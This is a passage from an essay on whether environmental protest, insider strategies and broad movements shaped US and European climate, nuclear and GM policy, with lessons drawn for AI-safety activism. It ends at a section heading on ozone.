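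The birth results also look large. Ten millimetres more rain was associated with an increase of 0.3 percentage points in births with abnormalities, compared with a usual rate of about 1 per cent. Hungerman and Moorthy found no reliable effect on low birthweight, although one might have expected it to become more common too. An increase in fetal deaths could have hidden such an effect.

*When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a blog post about an earlier study of rallies, raises a more general doubt about rainfall studies. Neighbouring places share their weather, so thousands of rainfall readings may amount to only five or ten independent observations. Hungerman and Moorthy partly answer this by repeating their analysis with rain from other April days between 1968 and 1990, which was just as regional. The Earth Day results stood out from those for the other days about as clearly as the original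 statistics suggested, although the carbon monoxide result was only marginally significant. *Do Protests Work?*, a critical review of this research, accepts some of the usual complaints about rainfall studies but defends Hungerman and Moorthy's.

The evidence is weakest for the first step, that rain reduced attendance. The best evidence comes from a 1973 survey of 1,300 young adults, of whom only 48 reported joining a demonstration or protest in 1970. In most versions of the analysis, 4 millimetres of rain lowered reported participation by a little under one percentage point, but the estimate changes with the method.

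That figure is hard to reconcile with the effect on attitudes. The same amount of rain raised opposition to environmental spending by an average of about 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 3. If rain kept one person in a hundred at home, and only those people changed their views as a result, each of them would have had to move 5 points on a scale that spans only 2. Either rain did much more than keep people at home, or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

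Many people who planted trees or heard a lecture on Earth Day would not have called it a protest, so the survey probably missed them. Rain may also have shortened events and reduced press coverage. A successful day could leave behind a park or a local group that later influenced people who had never attended. Among those who were under 20 in 1970, people who later moved to a community showed roughly the same size of effect as people who had stayed, although the estimate for those from other states was imprecise. This fits the idea that Earth Day changed places as well as the people who took part.

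None of this shows whether Earth Day caused the national laws. The Clean Air Act applied in both wet and dry counties, so comparing them cannot detect any effect Earth Day had through Congress.

### Protest, public opinion and Congress

Sociologists have compared the number of protests over several decades with the number of environmental laws Congress passed, but they disagree about whether the protests influenced Congress.

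Jon Agnone of the University of Washington reported the most encouraging results for protesters. An early version of his work, described in the university's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004), covered 406 environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994. He counted protests using the *New York Times* index. Each protest in a given year was associated with about 2.2 per cent more environmental bills, while lobbying, petitions and court cases had little effect. Public opinion mattered only when protests drew politicians' attention to it.

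The final version, *Amplifying Public Opinion* (2007), extended the period to 1998. According to Grist's *Where does our power originate*, the estimated effect of each protest fell to 1.2 per cent, and public opinion now had some influence of its own, which protest strengthened considerably. Twenty protests in a year would mean about 24 per cent more laws on the later estimate and 44 per cent more on the earlier one. A firmly established effect should not change so much with a few more years of data and a revised analysis.

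Ordinary politics mattered far more than protests. In the 2004 version, a bill was 75 per cent more likely to pass when Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, and more than 200 per cent more likely in an election year. Each protest raised the likelihood by 2.2 per cent, so it would take about 90 protests to match the effect of an election year.

Olzak and Soule (2009), in *Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation*, studied 1961 to 1990 and found that protest had no direct effect on whether laws passed. Action through institutional channels did lead to more congressional hearings on the environment, and protest increased after institutional activity rose. If institutional activity prompts protest, anyone who simply compares the number of protests with the number of laws will credit protesters with some laws that were already on their way to passing.

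Agnone later helped to narrow the disagreement in *Movement organizations, synergistic tactics and environmental public policy* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2010), which covered the same three decades as Olzak and Soule. Every kind of activity was associated with more hearings, and the growth of national organisations had the strongest association. They found evidence of a direct effect on laws only when protest and institutional activity were both high. Giugni, in *Useless Protest?*, similarly found that the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements had little or no effect on policy between the mid-1970s and 1995 unless protest coincided with favourable public opinion and allies in office.

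The studies mostly agree that movements can get a subject onto the agenda, but disagree about whether they can get a law passed. In Germany, a 2023 study by Schürmann, summarised in the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026*, found that members of parliament posted more about climate change and engaged more with climate policy in debates after school strikes in their districts. This finding also concerns attention, and giving a speech is a much smaller concession than casting a vote. The Fund pays for climate activism, so it has an interest in such findings.

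*Friends or Foes?* (Olzak, Soule and colleagues, 2014) found that the environmental movement's strongest allies in Congress were less likely than other sponsors to get their environmental bills passed. The successful sponsors belonged to the majority party and had voting records near the middle of Congress. Perhaps the strongest allies proposed bolder bills, which would have failed whoever sponsored them. Even so, a movement that wants a law passed may do better to win over a moderate than to elect another strong ally.

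The American studies all draw on the same few decades, and researchers could not assign protests at random. The studies provide some support for combining outside pressure with inside work, but very little for a precise estimate of each protest's effect. Grist's article relied too heavily on such an estimate when it claimed that Step It Up, a series of climate rallies with a $100,000 budget, would do more for federal policy than the $150 million a year that American environmental groups and foundations were spending on climate programmes.

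### Designing a victory

Six foundations commissioned *Design to Win* (2007) from California Environmental Associates. The report drew on advice from more than 150 experts to work out where a donor's money would prevent the most emissions. It set a target of cutting annual greenhouse gas emissions by 30 billion tonnes by 2030, about half of what the world would otherwise emit. Existing technology could achieve about 25 billion tonnes of that cut, and the plan's own priorities covered about 11 billion.

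The plan's first rule was "don't lose". A coal power station runs for fifty years or more, so every new one commits the world to decades of emissions, and China was then building the equivalent of two a week. The plan concentrated on the United States, the European Union, China and India, and on five sectors: power, industry, buildings, transport and forests. It also gave high priority to a legal cap on carbon emissions. Foundations were already giving about $200 million a year to climate work, and the plan called for another $600 million.

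Its planners argued, like Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that donors can be more patient than politicians or companies. They recommended spending the money on established organisations with local knowledge, on experts who could guide grants in each country, and on centres that would spread the best techniques. Their recommendations did not include building a mass membership.

In 2008 the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations created the ClimateWorks Foundation to carry out the plan and pledged more than $1 billion over five years. Hewlett alone committed $500 million, the largest grant in its history, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics*. The pledge roughly doubled what philanthropists were giving to reduce emissions, and ClimateWorks became a dominant funder almost immediately.

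*Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) reports that the new foundation paid the consultants McKinsey nearly $45 million, mostly to develop its strategy. McKinsey divided the world into six regions and five economic sectors, making a grid of thirty squares that staff called the "Sudoku", and estimated how many tonnes of emissions donors could save in each square.

The grid made very different projects comparable, which a donor with a billion dollars needs, but it could not account for the mood of the Senate. ClimateWorks and its allies bet heavily on winning both a global agreement at the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 and an American law to cap emissions. Copenhagen ended without a binding treaty, and the American bill failed the following summer.

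Hewlett and Packard then paid for an outside study of what had gone wrong and made it public. Gayle Peterson, who wrote it, called ClimateWorks "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". Her study found that the organisation had an unclear structure, did not listen well to criticism and failed to attract other donors. ClimateWorks did achieve some measurable cuts in emissions. Under new leadership, it reformed and became a place where about twenty funders could compare their plans.

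The original target had also narrowed the options ClimateWorks considered. In 2017 ClimateWorks and its backers switched from planning how to cut the most emissions by 2030 to planning how to reach net zero by 2050. Larry Kramer, Hewlett's president, recalled that "all sorts of things suddenly popped up that we weren't paying attention to", and ClimateWorks began to support removing carbon dioxide from the air. Several large funders with different targets might have noticed this option earlier. By 2019 foundations were giving between $1.6 billion and $1.8 billion a year to climate work, but critics still complained that applicants had to fit the strategy of a closed network.

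### The climate bill of 2009 and 2010

The bill at the centre of the American effort would have set up a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. Suppose two companies each emit 100 tonnes and receive permits for 80. One can cut emissions for $10 a tonne and the other for $50. If each cuts 20 tonnes, they spend $1,200 in total. If the first company instead cuts 40 tonnes and sells its 20 spare permits to the second, emissions fall by the same amount and the cuts cost $400 in total.

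Economists liked this efficiency, and companies liked the prospect of free permits. In 2007 General Electric, DuPont, Duke Energy and other large companies formed the US Climate Action Partnership with environmental groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. They negotiated a joint proposal, which influenced the bill that went before the House of Representatives. This was a nearly pure insider strategy, in which environmentalists gave powerful companies a say in how a limit on emissions would work in return for their support.

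It almost succeeded. In June 2009 the House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212. But in the Senate, supporters needed 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, and some Democrats from states that depended on coal or heavy industry were reluctant. The Democrats and their allies held 60 seats for only a few months, until a Republican won a special election in Massachusetts in January 2010. Lindsey Graham, the one Republican senator helping to write a compromise, withdrew in April. Democratic leaders gave up in July without holding a vote.

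In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol sought to explain why the climate bill failed by comparing it with the health reform that the same Congress passed in March 2010. She concluded that supporters of the climate bill had relied on bargaining in Washington and lacked organised support in the rest of the country. Supporters of health reform had built a nationwide network that could put pressure on legislators in their own districts.

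Both bills came up under the same president and Senate rules, and during the same recession, when about one American worker in ten was unemployed. None of these can fully explain why one passed and the other failed.

These factors may still explain part of the difference, because they did not affect the two bills equally. Health reform came first and passed the Senate in December 2009, while the Democrats still had 60 votes. A recession also does more damage to a bill that will raise electricity prices than to one that promises people insurance. Democrats had wanted health reform for decades but were divided by region on climate. With only two cases, nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to organisers.

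Opponents' money is another possible explanation. *Another avenue of action* (Ard, 2020) studies how companies used political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign donations, while industry-funded think tanks attacked climate science. *Building and Taking Collective Action*, a chapter of the textbook *The Climate Crisis*, cites a 2014 finding that 91 organisations opposed to climate action had a combined budget of more than $900 million a year. That is six times the $150 million in Grist's article, but the figures are not directly comparable because many of the 91 organisations also worked on other subjects. Health reform also had rich opponents, though its supporters had won over the drug companies in private negotiations.

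So health reform also depended on insider bargains, and its supporters combined them with local organising, as Johnson and colleagues found was associated with new environmental laws. The climate bill's failure is therefore better evidence against using an insider strategy alone than against using one at all.

In April 2010, three months before the Senate's leaders gave up on the bill, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico exploded and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The disaster did not save the bill. It even somewhat hurt its chances, because the sponsors had been offering more offshore drilling to win votes. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, complains that Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 also failed to bring progress. It argues that climate campaigners had plenty of crises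 and policy ideas, but that progress came only when school pupils, divestment campaigners and others outside the expert community began to push.

### One donor and many local fights

Beyond Coal, a campaign by the environmental group the Sierra Club, combined central funding with local pressure. In 2011 the foundation of Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, gave the campaign $50 million. The Sierra Club used this and other money to employ lawyers and organisers around the country, who worked with residents to oppose coal power stations one by one. They argued to state regulators that a station was too expensive to keep running, challenged its permits in court, and brought neighbours to hearings to talk about asthma and dirty water.

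This resembles the hypothetical case of a billionaire who pays organisers in two hundred towns. The campaign also targeted coal, which *Design to Win* had singled out. But the campaigners needed a decision from only one regulator or company at a time, rather than the votes of 60 senators, and a defeat in one state did not undo a victory in another.

Splitting one large fight into many small ones makes the result more predictable. Suppose a national law to close 500 power stations has a 40 per cent chance of passing. On average it closes 200 stations, but 60 per cent of the time it closes none. If campaigners instead fight each station separately, with a 40 per cent chance of closing each one, they also close 200 on average. If the outcomes are independent, they will almost always close between 170 and 230.

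This is an advantage against climate change, because every closed station helps. It would be worth much less against a weakest-link risk, where one lost fight could cancel all the victories.

More than half of the American coal power stations that were running in 2010 have since closed or announced a closing date, but Beyond Coal cannot take credit for all of them. In the same years, fracking made natural gas very cheap, wind and solar power fell in price, demand for electricity hardly grew, and federal rules on mercury made old stations expensive to run. The campaigners also chose their targets, and had good reason to start with stations that were already losing money. To measure the campaign's own effect, researchers would have to compare stations it fought early with similar ones it reached late or never.

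The campaigners may have mattered most where repairing an old coal station would have cost about as much as replacing it. A regulator choosing between the two is more likely to hear the case for replacement if somebody has paid an expert to make it. Many closures will also be hard to reverse, because an owner who has demolished a station is unlikely to rebuild it. A closure is less secure while the station is still standing. In May 2025, for example, the federal government ordered a Michigan station to stay open, about a week before its owner planned to close it.

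Smaller campaigns have used a similar mixture of pressure and negotiation. *Building and Taking Collective Action* describes a campaign, begun in 2020, to get the University of California's ten campuses to stop burning fossil fuels. About 3,500 staff, teachers and students signed a petition, unions representing 50,000 workers supported it, and organisers protested and met university leaders. Within a year, several campuses had set aside money to plan the change. The chapter argues that groups do best when they combine quick mobilisation with a lasting structure, since the energy of a protest soon fades without an organisation to keep people involved. However, the chapter is written in support of grassroots climate action, and campaigns that quietly collapsed are harder to find than successful ones.

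### The 2022 law and its partial repeal

Congress finally passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. The Democrats who wrote it had learned from the failure of cap and trade, so instead of limiting emissions, it mainly offered tax credits to people and companies that bought electric cars, built wind and solar farms or made batteries in the United States. They used a budget procedure that avoids the 60-vote rule, and the bill passed the Senate 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie.

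Both outsiders and insiders could claim some credit. Young activists in groups such as the Sunrise Movement had campaigned for years for a Green New Deal and helped to make climate change a priority for Democratic candidates. But the final text came from private talks between the Senate's Democratic leader and Joe Manchin, a senator from the coal state of West Virginia. Manchin was near the middle of the Senate and could decide what would pass, and he obtained concessions for oil and gas. The studies of earlier environmental laws would lead one to expect roughly this result, with activists influencing the agenda and a centrist legislator influencing the content.

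Supporters also hoped that Republicans would be reluctant to repeal the law, because much of the new investment went to districts with Republican representatives, who would presumably not want to lose the jobs. In 2025 some House Republicans asked their leaders to keep the credits, but nearly all of those members then voted for a budget law that removed or shortened many of the credits. The Senate passed it by 51 votes to 50. It ended the credits for buyers of electric cars within three months and gave developers of new wind and solar farms only a short time to qualify. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and large batteries largely survived.

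A mixed strategy was therefore enough to pass a law but not to keep all of it in force for three years. Spreading the benefits widely did not create organised defenders strong enough to overcome loyalty to a party and its president. The factories that companies had already built with the law's help remained, and their workers kept their experience.

The laws of the early 1970s have lasted much longer. The Senate passed its version of the Clean Air Act by 73 votes to none, and the Act is still in force, although later governments have weakened or strengthened the rules made under it. Earth Day may have contributed to that agreement, but it also took place before the parties divided over the environment. Broad support in Congress could therefore explain why these laws lasted longer, whether or not mass protest produces more lasting laws than a mixed strategy does.

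### Change without full consensus

Bess considers a longer period and is more optimistic. In *Lessons from the Green Movement* (2022), a chapter of *Planet in Peril*, he argues that since the 1950s environmentalists have deeply changed how societies produce energy, run businesses and live, without ever getting everyone to agree. They did this by trying many strategies in many places over decades, though they have not achieved a sustainable economy. Bess thinks a similar approach is the most promising way to build global governance for dangerous technologies.

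This reading fits the American evidence fairly well. The movement survived the collapse of the climate bill in 2010 because other people were fighting coal stations, suing companies or organising students, and their work did not depend on the Senate. The defeat would have done much more damage if every donor and campaigner had followed a single plan.

Bess also expects climate change to unite people more than other dangers do, because countries gain no military advantage by emitting more carbon than their rivals, the harm is tangible and affects everyone, and it grows gradually enough for people to notice and respond. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI lack most of these features. The green movement has also had about sixty years to try things, lose and try again, and campaigners against those dangers may have far less time.

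## Whether broad movements turn partisan, drift or choose the wrong target

Congress passed the environmental laws of the early 1970s with large majorities from both parties, but the climate law of 2022 got no Republican votes. If every large movement ends up aligned with one party, people who want to prevent existential risks have a reason to keep their movement small. Growth might also pull a movement away from its original goals, draw attention to its most aggressive members, or put millions of people behind a campaign against the wrong technology.

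### How the American parties came to disagree

In most years between 1974 and 2012, the General Social Survey asked Americans whether the government spent too little on the environment. In the late 1970s Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that it did. Republican support then rose faster, and by the end of the 1980s the gap had closed. In 1990 more than 70 per cent of each party wanted more spending. Over the next twenty years Democratic support hardly changed, while Republican support fell sharply. On similar questions, Gallup found a gap of 15 points in 1997 and more than 50 in 2021.

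Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, tried to explain this change in a 2024 study. The first of four posts about the study, *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, compares the environment with other issues and the United States with other countries. In a 2023 Gallup poll on 24 issues, two tied for the widest gap between the parties: government health care and whether protecting the environment should take priority over developing energy. When Pew surveyed 17 rich countries in 2021, seven had no significant gap on climate, and the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. France and South Korea are about as partisan overall as the United States, but their parties hardly differ on the environment.

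Heninger concludes that the partisan split over climate change was not inevitable. A belief in small government cannot explain it, because Republicans already held that belief in the 1980s. Even so, the Reagan administration helped set up the UN's panel on climate science, and in 1992 the Senate approved the UN climate convention without recording individual votes.

His own explanation, summarised in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, is that particular people chose particular allies. Al Gore, a Democrat, led congressional hearings in the 1980s against cuts to climate research. Environmentalists and climate scientists worked with him and did not look for a Republican of similar standing. In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition to oppose climate policy, and the industry partnered with conservative think tanks.

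According to Heninger, two badly designed policies then made matters worse. In 1993, with Gore as vice-president, the Clinton administration proposed taxing energy by the British thermal unit (BTU). The tax exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, which a carbon tax would have spared because they also emit very little carbon. Industries asked for exemptions, each exemption encouraged further requests, and Congress eventually passed only a small petrol tax. In 1994 Republicans won the House of Representatives for the first time in forty years. Some members who had supported the BTU tax lost votes over it, although gun control and Newt Gingrich's unusually national campaign also helped the Republicans.

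In 1997 the US Senate resolved unanimously not to support any treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but not from developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol was such a treaty, and President Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. His administration had run a publicity campaign for the treaty. Surveys taken before and after the campaign found the same overall level of support, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

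Becoming partisan does not seem to have helped the environmental movement. Public support stayed flat or fell, and Congress passed major environmental laws less often. Presidents also began to reverse one another's decisions. Since 2016 the United States has joined the Paris climate agreement, left it, rejoined it and left again.

### Advice for other movements

In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger advises other campaigners above all to look for allies in both parties, including congressional staff and think-tank analysts, and not to give up once the parties begin to divide. As late as 1995, only one conservative think tank regularly questioned climate science. Gore might have made his 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* less divisive by working on it with a Republican such as John McCain, who supported a limit on emissions.

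Heninger also warns against proposing a flawed bill and losing, because that gives opponents something unpopular to campaign against. He recommends avoiding positions on unrelated issues and working on local problems, where people get fewer cues from national party leaders. He thought in 2024 that AI safety resembled climate change in the 1980s, because most people had not yet made up their minds about it. He admits it is risky to learn too much from a single movement.

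### Whether environmentalists could have prevented it

A critic who wrote a mock peer review of Heninger's study agreed that the parties had split but doubted the explanation. The critic found little evidence about what environmental groups themselves did in the early 1990s. Gore and Clinton were politicians, and even if their decisions mattered, environmentalists may not have been able to change them. Heninger also never works through an alternative history, which would need to explain which Republicans environmentalists should have approached, what they could have offered them, and why those Republicans would have stayed loyal once oil companies objected.

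Heninger reaches his conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations, and the critic thinks he overlooked an important one. Environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had opposed interests, and each side was powerful enough to win over a major party. The conflict may have started in the 1990s because that was when politicians first proposed measures that would seriously reduce the companies' profits. If so, a well-designed carbon tax would have provoked the same opposition as the BTU tax, and coal companies might have fought it even harder. The critic adds that without Gore, neither party might have taken climate change seriously.

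In the LessWrong discussion of *Environmentalism in the United States is unusually partisan*, Heninger answered a similar question by pointing to the United States in the 1980s and to countries such as Britain and France. But these comparisons do not distinguish his explanation from the critic's, because American politicians had not yet proposed costly climate measures in the 1980s and France produces almost no coal or oil. Norway, Canada and Australia would be more informative comparisons because they have large fossil fuel industries.

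Britain, which has North Sea oil, is a better example for Heninger, but it has become less convincing since the 2021 survey. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which her party had supported in 2008.

These objections don't undermine the polling or Heninger's narrower point that neither small-government ideology nor general partisanship is enough to explain the split. His claim that environmentalists could have prevented it is only a plausible guess. A new movement would still lose little by following his advice about allies, even if this only delayed a split. But if the critic is right, people who want to restrict AI should expect organised opposition, even if they choose their allies carefully, as soon as their proposals threaten the companies' profits.

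### Many people or many causes

Leicht's advice against building an AI safety movement looks wise if environmentalism became partisan because environmental groups adopted other left-wing causes and drove Republicans away. But if the split came mainly from alliances made by a few powerful insiders (politicians, scientists, executives and think tanks), a more varied membership might have kept the movement acceptable to both parties.

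The timing fits the second explanation better. Nearly twenty years after the huge turnout for the first Earth Day, the parties still agreed on environmental spending. The alliances with Gore and the think tanks came shortly before the public divided. Environmental groups seem to have taken positions on unrelated issues such as abortion in the 1990s or 2000s, though nobody has established exactly when, so these positions may have deepened the split more than they caused it. The surveys about Kyoto also suggest voters followed their leaders.

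A movement can be broad because it contains many kinds of people or because it supports many causes, but supporting more causes can narrow the range of people who support it. Suppose 60 per cent of the public agrees with a movement's main demand. The movement then takes positions on three unrelated issues, and 60 per cent of people agree with each one, independently of their other views. Only 13 per cent of the public now agrees with all four positions. The movement would lose fewer supporters than this suggests, because most people will support a group they partly disagree with. But if all three new positions came from the same party's programme, the supporters it lost would mostly be that party's opponents.

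The Sierra Club, which ran the Beyond Coal campaign, is often cited as an example of mission drift. *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*, the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a *New York Times* report, describes how the group gave up its sole focus on climate change for a broader agenda. The club then lost 60 per cent of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019, held three rounds of layoffs and faced a projected deficit of $40 million.

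Karpf (2025), in *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement*, disputes this account. He sits on the club's board, so he has an interest in defending it, but he also studies social movements professionally. He blames the pandemic for more than half of the club's internal troubles, because volunteers who had met in person moved to video calls and lost some of their trust in one another. He says the disputed changes mostly concerned pay and workplace procedures, and that the club kept campaigning on climate throughout. He also notes that members and money poured in during Trump's first term. A count that starts in 2019 therefore partly measures the end of that surge. Comparing the club with environmental groups that kept a narrow agenda over the same years would help show how much damage the club's wider agenda did.

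Karpf points out that the club has changed its scope before. For about its first sixty years it worked almost entirely on public land. In the 1960s it took up pesticides and toxic waste, over the objections of a director who dismissed Rachel Carson, the author of *Silent Spring*, as "some woman who is not a scientist". If the other directors had agreed with him, the club would probably have contributed much less to the campaigns for clean air and water that followed.

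Taking up a new cause is not mission drift if it helps with the original one. Pesticides poison wild animals and rivers, so opposing them served the club's original purpose, but abortion has a much weaker link to wilderness. By this test, a group worried about existential risk could campaign for independent inspection of AI models without drifting, but not for better redundancy pay. The group could also track how much of its money and staff time still goes to its original goal.

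### What radicals do to moderates

A movement that accepts everyone will attract some people who want to block roads or smash windows. Their effect on support for moderate groups in the same movement is called the radical flank effect. It could be positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative if the public blames the whole movement. Historical cases rarely show which happened, because radicals may turn to extreme tactics when moderates are already gaining support.

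Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem with two online experiments on a total of 2,772 people. In the climate experiment, participants read about a group, Climate Action Today, which held peaceful marches in some versions, while in others it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and its members threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning. Average support for the moderates was 69 out of 100 after the peaceful version and 73 after the violent one. The other experiment, on animal rights, found a gain of about the same size, roughly a seventh of a standard deviation.

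The difference came from the radicals' tactics. When Climate Action Today demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year but protested peacefully, the moderates gained no support. PauseAI and MIRI also make radical demands peacefully, so these experiments give little reason to think that the two groups make other AI safety groups look more moderate.

The radicals also lost more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, extreme tactics lowered support for the radicals by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderates by 0.24 on the same scale. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favoured a positive effect for the moderates, since participants read about both groups within a short time. Nobody in the experiment tried to blame the moderates for what the radicals did, either, whereas Leicht expects opponents of AI safety to do so.

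In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on real protests. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, an earlier account of the survey, reports that the share of people supporting the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased the most tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

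Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the protest explains only about a third of this rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, compared with a 0.06-point rise in average support. A UN climate conference in the same fortnight could account for much of the rest. The conference might also have made some people more interested in climate change, and so both more aware of Just Stop Oil and more supportive of Friends of the Earth, in which case even 0.02 would be too high.

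Social Change Lab also found weak signs of polarisation. People who were more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less if they felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, and more if they felt a strong one.

Other researchers have not found the benefit, or have found it only in some places. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment in which 8,001 French people read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for measures such as a carbon tax. The extreme protests did not increase support for a moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a milder result from two smaller studies, of 178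 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme protests turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that the protests reduced support for the wider movement.

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined whether German news coverage of Last Generation, whose members blocked traffic, changed attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. The researchers used an AI model to rate 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. Within a month of increased coverage, articles and comments in left-leaning outlets became more favourable to the moderates than the researchers would otherwise have expected, while comments in right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Over longer periods these gains did not appear, and the only clear effect on attitudes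 to the moderates was a negative one among left-leaning commenters. People who comment on news sites are hardly typical of the public, but the researchers could follow them for years, which is impossible in an experiment lasting a few minutes.

Radicals get attention, though not always for their cause. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that British newspapers mentioned the group far more often than Friends of the Earth. A news database most often classed these articles as civil unrest or crime. It put almost as many under tennis as under climate change, because the group had disrupted Wimbledon. The protests did not turn the public against Britain's net-zero emissions policy, and they helped make new oil and gas licences a political issue. Their effects on support for climate activism and on the government's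 treatment of protesters were less clear. Berglund and colleagues describe the survey evidence for a positive flank effect as very small.

Moderates therefore seem most likely to benefit from radical protest for a few weeks, among people who already sympathise with them. A movement trying not to become partisan needs to persuade other people, and some evidence suggests that radical protest puts them off. None of these studies tested anything as serious as the attack on Sam Altman's home, so they cannot show that moderates would keep their support after a similar attack.

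### Closing reactors before coal stations

A movement can keep the support of several parties and still choose the wrong target. In June 2011 the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close all the country's nuclear power stations by the end of 2022.

Germany's anti-nuclear movement was broad from the start. In 1975 winegrowers, farmers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in a conservative part of the south-west, and the power company eventually abandoned the project. Opponents of nuclear power later helped found the Green Party, which entered the national government in 1998 and negotiated a gradual phase-out. Chancellor Angela Merkel decided in 2010 to let the reactors run longer, but changed her mind after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Eight of the country's 17 reactors closed that year, and the last three closed in April 2023.

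The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that the phase-out cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They used hourly records from power stations to work out how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal power and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and most of the estimated cost came from additional deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the paper put these at about 1,100 a year.

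Closing the reactors also removed the risk of an accident, but that risk would have to be very high to justify the cost. If an accident like Fukushima would cost €200 billion, closing the eight reactors would have to prevent one every 67 years to be worth €3 billion a year. The world's reactors have had two accidents on that scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, eight reactors would have one every 1,250 years, so the German reactors would have had to be nearly twenty times as dangerous as the world average.

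The campaigners' allies in the government that negotiated the first phase-out also did some good. From 2000, that government guaranteed high prices for solar power, and the resulting demand helped make solar panels cheap worldwide. But Germany could have bought the same panels and closed its coal stations before its nuclear ones. In the United States, Beyond Coal used similar local pressure against coal, the more harmful fuel.

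### Tomato purée and engineered viruses

In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled, cost less than the same amount of ordinary purée, and sold well. By 1999 the chains had withdrawn them.

Scientists had found nothing wrong with the genetically modified (GM) tomatoes. In March 1996 British ministers admitted that beef from cattle with the brain disease BSE had probably infected people, after years of official assurances that it was safe. Later that year American GM soya began to arrive in Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid it. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against it, newspapers joined in, and supermarkets competed to remove GM ingredients from their own products. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. EU farmers still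 grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

The public's fears did not follow the opinion of scientists, who were much less worried. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were less safe to eat than other foods. In a survey Pew published in 2015, 88 per cent of American scientists thought GM foods were safe, compared with 37 per cent of American adults. The gap on nuclear power was smaller, with 65 per cent of scientists and 45 per cent of the public in favour of building more reactors. Most of the scientists surveyed were not specialists in either subject.

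Some objections to GM crops do not depend on whether the crops are safe to eat. Where farmers relied on crops that tolerate a weedkiller, weeds evolved to tolerate it too, and a few companies own the patents on many of the seeds. Someone who opposed GM crops for these reasons could accept the National Academies' findings on food safety without changing their mind.

American farmers kept planting GM crops even though most Americans doubted that the food was safe, so public opinion alone was not enough to stop the technology. European campaigners could also pressure a few supermarket chains, each of which could remove GM ingredients without waiting for a law.

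Both campaigns are evidence that people can stop a profitable technology, though each succeeded only in some countries, while others kept their reactors or GM crops. Stopping a technology in one region may satisfy people who do not want to eat GM food or live near a reactor. But it would not be enough against an engineered virus, which could spread from any country that still allowed people to engineer viruses.

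The campaigners also concentrated on the less dangerous uses of genetic engineering. In 2001, while Europe was still arguing about GM food, Australian researchers published results showing that they had accidentally made a deadlier mousepox virus. No comparable mass movement formed against such research. Shoppers could boycott tomato purée but had no similar way to put pressure on a virus laboratory. A movement against AI that chose its targets for the same reasons might drive chatbots out of schools but have little effect on the largest training runs.

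## Ozone, nuclear weapons and gene splicing: when expert agreement was enough

No mass movement formed against dangerous virus research, but scientists and officials have sometimes restrained a technology without one. People who favour quiet coordination often cite the treaty that protects the ozone layer, nuclear arms control, and the rules biologists wrote in the 1970s for splicing genes. The public contributed to all three, to different degrees and at different stages.

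### The end of the CFC spray can

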